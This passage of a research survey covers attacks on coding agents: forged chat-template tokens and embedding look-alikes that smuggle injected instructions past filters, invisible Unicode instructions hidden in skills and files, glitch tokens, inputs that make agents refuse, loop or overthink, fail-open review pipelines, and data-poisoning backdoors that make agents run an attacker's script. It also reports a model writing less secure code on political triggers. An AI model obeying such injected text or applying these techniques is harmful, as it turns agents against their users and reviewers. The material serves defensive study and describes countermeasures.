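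The templates it found succeeded in 79.76% of AgentDojo attacks on average, across seven closed-source agents that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 models. Deng and colleagues also assessed 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker run code. With automation, an attacker therefore doesn't need to know the target's template or adapt each attack by hand. The cause of these successes is less clear, because outsiders cannot see which tokens a closed model received. The AgentDojo tasks involve banking and messages rather than programming, so these rates are only a rough guide to coding agents.

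### Separating the token from its text

A forged marker has a spelling and a token, and an experiment that changes the spelling usually changes both. Zhan and colleagues kept the spelling fixed. They used 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action and 400 in which the attacker wanted the user's data. In each case, the forged text appeared to end the tool result and start a system message. They prepared three versions of every prompt that decode to identical bytes:

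- In the reserved version, the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens, as they do by default.
- In the split version, the markers reach the model as ordinary subwords, the pieces of words that make up the normal vocabulary.
- In the matched version, the markers stay reserved, but the researchers break ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into small pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

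The matched version is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and the extra tokens might themselves change what the model does. Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. The two versions have the same text and the same length, so the gap measures how much the reserved tokens are worth to the attacker. For comparison, a plain version used written role names instead of markers.

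| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
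| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The reserved and matched versions differ by at most 1.7 points, so the extra tokens have little effect. On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens account for 39 to 66 points of attack success. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a forged template without the reserved tokens succeeded less often than plain role names.

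Qwen3-8B responds mostly to the spelling. Capitalizing one letter in each split marker cut the attack's success rate for harmful actions by 39 points, but changed it by less than 5 points in the other three families. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning that Qwen3-8B normally writes before it acts, the attack still worked with reserved tokens, but its success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. This widened the identity gap for harmful actions from 8 to 50 points. The model can apparently reason from the spelling that a new message has begun, but doesn't need to when it sees a reserved token.

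These results contradict an earlier finding. Deng and colleagues split the markers into single characters on the same model, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack worked because of the tag-like text. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this tiny shift on their own data, but found that the same split also cut the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. Deng and colleagues had measured the probability after the model had already started to write a tool call, when it was too close to 100% to show the effect. On Llama-3.1, the same probability fell by 40 points.

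The gap is smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete a whole task and the attack has to achieve its goal. Over 409 task pairs, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. Forged templates succeed less often on AgentDojo, so their success rate has less room to fall.

### The authority of one learned vector

A model uses each token's integer to look up a list of numbers, the token's input vector, which is adjusted during training. A glitch token has a poorly trained vector because it rarely appears in the training data. A reserved marker, by contrast, appears at every message boundary in the conversational training data and almost nowhere else. Zhan and colleagues suggest that its vector therefore becomes a learned signal that a new message has begun, possibly one that contains instructions.

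They tested this by replacing only the vectors at the forged markers and leaving every token in place. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vectors, 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated reserved token, and 58.4% with the average of the marker's subword vectors. The most similar vector from an ordinary token gave 98.4%, so an ordinary token's vector can work as well as the marker's own. On Qwen3-8B, another reserved token's vector kept the attack at full strength, but no ordinary vector did better than split markers.

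Comparing models before and after conversational training supports this account. Zhan and colleagues measured whether three models preferred the attacker's tool over the user's more strongly when the markers were reserved tokens than when they were split. Before the training, reserved markers made no difference in one model and weakened the preference slightly in another and clearly in the third. After it, they strengthened the preference in all three, though by very different amounts.

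An attacker who cannot replace vectors inside someone else's server can still type an ordinary token whose vector is similar to a reserved token's. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues used this method in *MetaBreak* (2025) to get past services that delete reserved tokens from user input. They wanted to make chatbots answer forbidden requests, but the same substitution works on agents. Zhan and colleagues split every marker into subwords as a defense, then searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model for one that restored the attack. The table gives the attacker's best success rate for harmful actions.

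| Model | No defense | Defense, six simple respellings | Defense, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defense looks strong against simple respellings on three of the models, but the search removes most of that protection. On those three models, the best replacement was an ordinary token with a vector similar to the marker's. The replacement need not resemble the marker, so a filter that looks for the marker's characters would miss it. The search requires the model's weights, which are public for these models.

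### Encoding untrusted text as ordinary text

The fix for forged reserved tokens is to encode all outside text as ordinary subwords, whichever channel it arrives through. Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models, provides a tokenizer option that does this, but only for tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations declare the role markers special but not the tokens that mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Outside text can still produce those tokens with the option on, and the software raises no error.

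Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves tool-protocol tokens intact. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 256 models and found that 56.6% remained open to forgery with the option on. The figure was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

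The omission matters for agents because they receive most hostile text through tool results. Zhan and colleagues built a forgery using only the tool-protocol tokens that the option doesn't cover, and found identity gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models they tested. But this forgery succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message, so the option does block the more dangerous forgery.

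A complete fix has to keep the template separate from the content until both are tokens. In Yang and colleagues' version, the server first fills the template with placeholders and writes its reserved tokens directly as integers. It then encodes the remaining text with a copy of the tokenizer whose table of reserved strings is empty, so no text it encodes can produce a reserved token. In their test of 16,415 altered marker strings, standard tokenization turned 27.3% into a reserved token, the Hugging Face option 5.1%, and their method none.

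Zhan and colleagues describe a similar encoder and warn against the shortcut of calling the tokenizer's core algorithm directly. The shortcut handles marker strings correctly, so it would pass a quick test, but it also drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. Lost indentation could change how a coding agent interprets a Python file. A few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, keep reserved tokens in their main vocabulary and need an additional constraint.

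The correct encoder has very little effect on ordinary use. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without it. Deleting marker strings from the input is simpler but damages text that legitimately contains them, such as the source code of a chat program. When Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a passage, accuracy was 59.9% with their encoder, 2.2% with deletion and 8.5% with no defense. Accuracy with no defense was low partly because a model that copies a real end marker ends its own message.

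How much protection this gives depends on the prompt's other defenses. Yang and colleagues gave five models a task with no warning about injections and hid in its data an instruction to output a certain string. The plain instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time. Putting it in a forged user message raised the success rate to 92.8% without reserved tokens and 99.9% with them. Imitating the look of a marker therefore added 30.4 points, while using the reserved tokens added only another 7.1.

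The models in this test had little reason to resist, which seems to explain why the gaps were much smaller than those Zhan and colleagues found. When Yang and colleagues warned the models to treat the user's message as data, the plain instruction succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. A forged user message still succeeded 98.3% of the time, and removing the reserved tokens cut this to 50.0%. That 48-point difference is close to what Zhan and colleagues found on the same model. The warning did not protect gpt-oss-20b at all, while on Gemma-4-31B it stopped nearly every attack by itself.

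The encoder reduced the success rate of forged tool results from 33.1% to 7.4% across the two models whose templates have a tool role, though almost all of the drop came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B. It raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0% in the test without a warning. Yang and colleagues note that, with the encoder, the forged text stays inside the user's message instead of starting a new one, and the models obeyed it more often there. Operators should still use the encoder, since it removes a forgery that no legitimate message needs, but it should not be their only defense.

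### Characters that a reviewer cannot see

Encoding outside text as ordinary subwords does not stop attacks that use hidden characters, because the model already receives those characters as ordinary tokens. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a deprecated block of "tag" characters that mirrors the printable English letters, digits and punctuation. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains that virtually no font draws these characters, yet several leading models read them as text and follow instructions written in them. A developer reviewing a file that contains such instructions sees blank space in their place.

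When a marker is written with look-alike characters, a reviewer sees the familiar marker but the tokenizer receives different characters. Zhan and colleagues cite a test from *ChatInject* in which look-alikes reduced a forged template's success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as a plain injection. A look-alike can get past a filter that searches for the exact marker, but the tokenizer won't convert it to the reserved token.

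Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how readily models follow invisible text. Each prompt contained a visible trivia question and a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves wrote the instruction in tag characters for some prompts and, for others, in a binary code of zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The study included 8,308 graded answers from five models, all since overtaken by newer ones.

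Without tools, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 16.9% of the time. When they could run Python code, the rate rose to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.7% to 51.1% for Claude Opus 4, and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2. The models often wrote a short program to decode the characters. This is a concern for coding agents, which can nearly always run code, but most of the increase came from prompts that also told the model about the encoding. Without that hint, the rates were between 0% and 11% with a code tool and at most 1.1% without one. The rates without a hint would usually apply to an attacker who can only edit a web page.

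Demonstrations on real coding agents show that hints are not always necessary. *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes adding invisible tag characters to a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Claude Code, set to approve shell commands automatically, followed the hidden text and ran one. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. Skills are a good place for an attacker to hide text because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in them. These are single successes chosen for demonstration, so they don't show how often the attack works.

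Embrace The Red had also found the flaw in other agents. *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how hidden text could make that agent call tools. *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that a file that looked empty steered Windsurf when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Windsurf's own SWE-1 model detected the hidden characters but could not read them as instructions. The flaw is therefore in the model, but the harness can still block it. Sourcegraph fixed the problem in its agent, according to *Amp Code*. In the blog's retest of the skill attack on February 10, 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused.

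Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences before the text reaches the model. Deleting every zero-width character would be a mistake, because Indic scripts and many emoji need them.

Attackers on GitHub seem to make little use of invisible characters so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the README files of the two million most-starred repositories and found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them, or 0.09%. They decoded every instance by hand and found that almost all were legitimate. Only one was an instruction to an agent reading the file, telling it to praise a certain contributor's work. But a project's maintainers write its README, and they have little reason to attack their own users.

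Outsiders are more likely to write in issues, pull requests and comments. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million of these for attacks hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives in the raw text. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of them tried to steal an agent's secrets. Some were worded as system messages in ordinary text, which requires no reserved token. Because the search covered only HTML comments, it would have missed any attack hidden in tag characters, so how common those are in issues remains unknown.

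When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed HTML comments from the text. However, two thirds of the 2,281 AI-directed comments they found came from projects coordinating their own agents, and removing all comments would break this coordination. Outsiders can imitate these comments, because anyone allowed to comment can type the same markers. Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the agents that read the markers verify who wrote them.

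## Inputs that make a coding agent stop, loop or produce nonsense

Attackers can disrupt a coding agent without getting it to follow their instructions. Some inputs make the model misread a name, refuse to continue, reason for far too long or repeat the same tool calls. Often this only wastes time and money. It becomes a security problem when the agent is responsible for a check, because the surrounding software may treat an unfinished check as one that found nothing.

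### Tokens the model barely learned

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges a frequent neighboring pair into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If that string is rare in the model's training data, training hardly adjusts the token's input vector, and the token becomes a glitch token.

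Some of these strings are junk, such as the phrases from lottery and adult websites that have single tokens in the tokenizer OpenAI's models shared from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Others are by-products of merging. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a token in Qwen3.8-27B. The tokenizer needs it as a step towards "Infrastructure", but the fragment seldom appears alone in real text, which probably explains why the model mishandles it.

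A glitch token in the input may cause a model to replace the token with another word, repeat itself or write nonsense. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model given the name of an icon library as one word described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the name contained a space. Coding agents can encounter such strings in product names, database fields and identifiers. An agent that can't reproduce a function's name exactly can't reliably edit or call the function.

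Tang and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. Glitches made up between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of a model's vocabulary. The definition is broad, since language models are generally poor at counting letters, and the models failed only the counting task on 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens.

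Glitch tokens may also weaken a model's refusals. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the tokens' input vectors cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 96.36% to 2.87%. In the *GlitchPatch* tests, harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted drew unsafe replies 23.4% of the time before repair and 6.1% after. The rates before repair differ so much that neither study is a good guide to the danger for a particular model. Both studies tested harmful requests rather than an agent's tool calls.

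### Searching a vocabulary for them

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, describe a way to find glitch tokens without testing the whole vocabulary. It asks the model to repeat a token *t* and measures the entropy of the model's prediction:

H(*t*) = −Σᵥ P(*v* | *t*) log P(*v* | *t*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and P(*v* | *t*) is the probability that the model gives to *v* as its next output. Entropy is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one token, and about 6.9 when it divides the probability evenly among 1,000 tokens. Glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones in every model Wu and colleagues tested.

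The search starts from the token with the shortest input vector, *t*₀, and considers the 32 tokens whose vectors lie closest to it. To avoid running the model on all of them, it estimates their entropy from the gradient, which gives the rate at which entropy changes as the vector moves:

H(*t*) ≈ H(*t*₀) + ∇H(*t*₀) · (*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₀)

Here *e*ₜ and *e*ₜ₀ are the two tokens' input vectors. The estimate is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays local. It runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

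Across ten models, an average of 612.0 of GlitchMiner's first 1,000 candidates and 980.1 of its first 2,000 were real glitch tokens. The best earlier method, Magikarp, which looks for unusual input vectors, averaged 553.9 and 885.6. But on Llama-3.1-8B, Magikarp found 664 in its first 1,000 candidates, while GlitchMiner found 568.

### Repair without retraining

One way to repair a glitch token is to stop the tokenizer from producing it, so that the model receives the same characters as smaller, familiar tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule behind every glitch token. On Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones. For instance, without the rule for a fragment of "Infrastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build the whole word. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.86% to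 12.74%.

GlitchPatch leaves the rules alone. It lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the glitch tokens, using a table prepared in advance. To build the table, it lists the ways to write each glitch token as a sequence of normal tokens, picks the eight most promising and tries them in test prompts. A replacement *p* for glitch token *g* gets the score

U(*g*, *p*) = N_fix / *m* − κ · N_reg / *m*₊ − λ · Δ / B

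The first term is the share of the *m* = 12 prompts that the replacement fixes. The second is the share of the *m*₊ previously successful prompts that it breaks, weighted by κ = 2. The last is a small penalty for the Δ extra tokens, with λ = 0.02 and a limit of B = 8. Suppose the model originally passes six prompts and fails six. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes all six failures and breaks one success scores 0.16. Another of the same length that fixes only four failures but breaks nothing scores 0.33. The highest-scoring replacement must also pass separate prompts not used to select it, or the original token stays.

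GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best alternative, which attaches a small trained component to the model, fixed 70.73%. GlitchPatch made no normal token worse because it never changes them, and it increased the average delay by less than 0.1%.

The gains were smaller on tasks closer to an agent's work. On text that contained glitch tokens, accuracy at completing code identifiers rose from 52.6% to 68.3%, and accuracy at exact copying rose from 39.5% to 65.7%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens can't be written any other way. The table works with only one version of one model. Rebuilding it takes up to about two hours on eight data-center GPUs, and only whoever runs the model's server can install it.

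### Ordinary text that derails or ends a reply

Some inputs that cause erratic output contain no glitch token. In July 2026, users found that a short, unfinished-looking message made Claude Opus 5 produce strange text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the model seemed to continue the user's message as if it were an incomplete document and, when asked about the result, attributed its own words to the user. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), the blog of a hobbyist who ran 649 trials, relays a suggestion that a divider of dashes leads Claude to treat the user's turn as unfinished. This behavior resembles role confusion. A poorly trained token is an unlikely cause because the message consists of common words and punctuation, although Tang and colleagues cite the case as a glitch token.

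A fixed string once stopped Claude far more predictably, by forcing it to refuse. Anthropic published the string so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal without writing a prompt that broke the rules. Such tests are useful because a Claude model can refuse partway through a reply, which leaves the application with half an answer and no explanation. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains how attackers could use the same string to stop other people's sessions.

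The string worked anywhere in the context. Claude Code stopped as soon as it read a file containing the string, which could also be placed in a log, support ticket or web page. The attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything, and the user's instructions made no difference.

The string stayed in the conversation history, so the next request produced another refusal. Restarting the program didn't help if it reloaded the same history. Someone had to delete the poisoned entry or start a new context. Frichette also links to a report of the string in malware, where it would presumably hinder analysts who used Claude to study the code.

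Anthropic had patched the behavior by May 2026, and Frichette now marks the technique as deprecated. The refusal was a documented feature of Anthropic's service, not strictly a model-level flaw. The crashes in *Token Injection* are not strictly model-level flaws either, since prompts made only of reserved tokens crash the software that serves the model.

### Reasoning that runs too long

Even without an attacker, reasoning models can write long, repetitive reasoning about a sum as simple as 2+3, according to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026). *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by hiding a decoy problem in material the model consults, along with a pretext for solving it. The attack barely affects the model's answer.

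Decoy problems make a model use the most tokens when they have many small steps that the model can check. Three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models backtrack and try again less often when a problem is too hard for them to verify their steps.

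In a later version of the study, the researchers tested coding agents by putting decoys in README files, source code and skill files, and counting the reasoning tokens per task.

| Agent and model | No attack | README | Source code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

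The largest increase is 12.7-fold, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 17-fold. The finished programs passed all their unit tests, so a developer who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong. The harm in a single session is small, because OpenCode's extra reasoning would cost about $2.30 even at the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro. The attack does more harm when a popular repository or skill adds that cost to thousands of sessions.

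Better models don't seem more resistant to attacks that lengthen their reasoning. On factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a backdoor that keeps a model reasoning without end, but the attacker must be able to tamper with the model itself.

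### Actions that repeat

An agent decides when a task is complete, partly based on text that outsiders wrote. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inserted text suggesting that the work was unfinished, such as an invented progress score or a demand for another round of verification. It measured the effect as *T*′/*T*, the number of steps under attack divided by the normal number.

Across eight models and 60 tasks, fixed prompts multiplied the number of steps the agent took by an average of 2.33, ranging from 1.31 on GLM-5 to 3.50 on GPT-4o-mini. Prompts tailored to each model's habits raised the average to 3.57 and the peak to 25. The tools were simulated and the tasks were general research questions, so these figures may not apply to programming. Mathematical tasks, where the agent could check its answer, were less affected. A coding agent with a good test suite can likewise check its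 work when it fixes a bug, but not when it reviews a design.

Tests help less if the attacker controls their output. In *CARI* (2026), a compromised backend responds to each failed validation with advice to rebuild the cache and try again.

A malicious tool can prolong the work and still deliver the right answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that returned the real result only after a long series of calls, each requiring the model to write out a long list. Across six models in a simulated agent, output grew by a factor of 66 to 658. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87. Llama-3.3-70B still completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% normally.

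A tool can keep an agent looping even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (2026) describes a status tool that correctly reports whether background updates have been reconciled. When the updates stopped, a Qwen agent finished in five calls. When they kept coming, it made 40 calls, 36 of them to check the status, and hit its 40-turn limit every time.

### Words that change the quality of code

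A malfunctioning agent can also keep running normally but produce worse results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant words in the system prompt affected code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a security company, combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the supposed customer and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts. A second language model judged whether the code was vulnerable.

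When the prompt included no description, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a follow-up, the model repeatedly left severe flaws in a website for a Uyghur group, including an admin panel open to anyone. Its site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

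The headline comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Tibet, because it changes both the industrial system and the location. Each description produced only 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs, and CrowdStrike chose this example from 121. The judge's results matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85. Random errors would affect both groups alike, but political words that carried over into the code might also have influenced the results.

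CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It favors the explanation that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these associations also affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. A more mundane possibility is that unusual descriptions make the model produce code that resembles the poorer code in its training data.

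The model's refusals are better evidence of political training. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after writing a full plan in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so an outside filter could not have caused the refusals.

Such words would be unreliable for an attacker because they shift the average result without guaranteeing any particular one. They would also be hard to filter out because they contain no instruction. CrowdStrike put them in the system prompt, so their effect in a file that the agent reads is unknown.

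### When silence counts as approval

Suppose a company's review agent reads every proposed code change, and the pipeline merges each change unless the agent reports a vulnerability. If text in a vulnerable change makes the model stop, the agent reports nothing and the pipeline merges the change. This pipeline fails open, meaning that it permits the action when the check breaks. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the record of such a stop can look like a normal completion.

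A pipeline that fails closed merges only after an explicit approval of that exact version of the code. The table compares the two rules.

| What the review agent does | Merge unless it objects | Merge only if it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the vulnerability | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refuses or crashes | Merged | Held |
| Loops until its budget runs out | Merged | Held |
| Writes nonsense | Merged | Held, if the pipeline requires a valid verdict |
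| Overlooks the vulnerability and approves | Merged | Merged |

Failing closed handles every malfunction that leaves the verdict missing, but it does not help when the verdict is wrong. An approval classifier needs the same rule, so that the tool call does not run if the classifier returns no answer.

Having people check the changes that the agent fails to review creates extra work and gives attackers a new way to cause disruption. If the company receives 200 changes a week and the agent fails on 2% of them for innocent reasons, people have to look at four. An attacker who submits 100 changes that stop the agent raises that to 104, and the team may be tempted to restore the old rule. Olejnik recommends marking these cases "assessment incomplete" and retrying them through a filter or another route that doesn't depend on the model. Reviews should also run separately, so that one refusal can't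 suppress a whole batch.

### Budgets, filters and audits

A step budget limits how many turns an agent may take, and a token budget limits how much it may read or write. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes endless loops to limits that are missing or cover only part of the loop. For example, an agent might have a limit on its own steps but none on the helpers it starts.

A budget needs to cover the whole task and count both steps and tokens. A limit on each reply doesn't cap the total. Zhou and colleagues capped replies at 16,384 tokens, but 40 such replies add up to 655,360. A step limit doesn't control the size of each step. The attacks used to test one defense, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), include padded tool results and injected messages of 128 KiB each, as well as false timeout errors that prompt retries.

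Even when an agent stays within a limit on tool calls, the limit only caps the loss. The agent in *OverServe* stayed within its limit and still made eight times as many calls as usual. A tighter limit would have reduced the loss further, but some legitimate coding tasks need hundreds of tool calls.

Removing the offending text works best when the text is fixed and known. A filter could have deleted Anthropic's test string from files, tool results and stored history before the model saw it. But decoy problems and false progress reports have no fixed wording, and three commercial and open-source injection detectors missed Kumar and colleagues' decoys entirely. When another model was used to strip out irrelevant material, it removed decoys tailored to the surrounding text but also cut answer accuracy by about half.

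If a filter deletes part of a file before a review agent reads it, the agent approves a version that differs from the one the pipeline will merge. It is safer to hold the change and show the original file to a person.

A vocabulary audit looks for glitch tokens before a model is deployed. The scanner garak prompts a model to repeat strings from a list of known glitch tokens, which is quick but can miss those specific to a new tokenizer. GlitchMiner searches more widely but needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can only test suspicious strings one at a time. An audit of single tokens also wouldn't have found a decoy puzzle, Anthropic's test string or the message that derailed Opus 5.

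## Backdoors planted through training data and model files

Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, unlike glitch tokens and runaway reasoning, which are accidents of training. In a coding agent, a backdoor's trigger can set off a tool call. An attacker can plant the backdoor through the public web text used for pretraining, the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, or the finished model file that a developer downloads.

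### How training stores a trigger

Training data pairs inputs *x* with desired outputs *y*. To poison it, the attacker copies some of the pairs, adds the trigger to each input and changes each output. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the poisoned set as

D_p = { (τ(*x*), π(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ S }

where S is the set of copied pairs, τ inserts the trigger and π substitutes the attacker's output. Training on the clean and poisoned pairs together rewards the model for its usual answer to *x* and for the attacker's answer to τ(*x*). The trigger is the only difference between the two inputs, so the model learns to switch its behavior when the trigger appears.

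An ordinary test suite doesn't contain the trigger, so it measures only how often the behavior appears without it. A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, since there are about 3.7 quadrillion ten-character strings of lowercase letters and digits.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made the idea widely known. As Syros and colleagues summarize it, a model wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on a cue such as the year in the prompt, and later safety training didn't remove the behavior. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), research also suggests that adversarial training may teach a model to recognize its trigger better instead of removing the behavior.

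### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

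The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. They ran each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

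The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

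The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

Anthropic describes these backdoors as simple and says they trigger low-stakes behaviors. Writing gibberish is much easier to learn than making a correct tool call at the right moment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger that switched a model's language from English to German slowly lost its effect as training continued on clean text.

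### From poisoned web text to an agent's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both of these open questions. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each one into a command-line agent. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model.

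The study compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were fake transcripts in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking changelogs, manuals and forum answers that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The study also compared two triggers: a rare string, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, and any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request could easily supply.

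The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which the finished agent, trained on declarations, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Demonstrations reached only 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a response pattern but doesn't correct a false statement the model has absorbed. Declarations are also harder to filter out than transcripts, which makes the problem worse for defenders.

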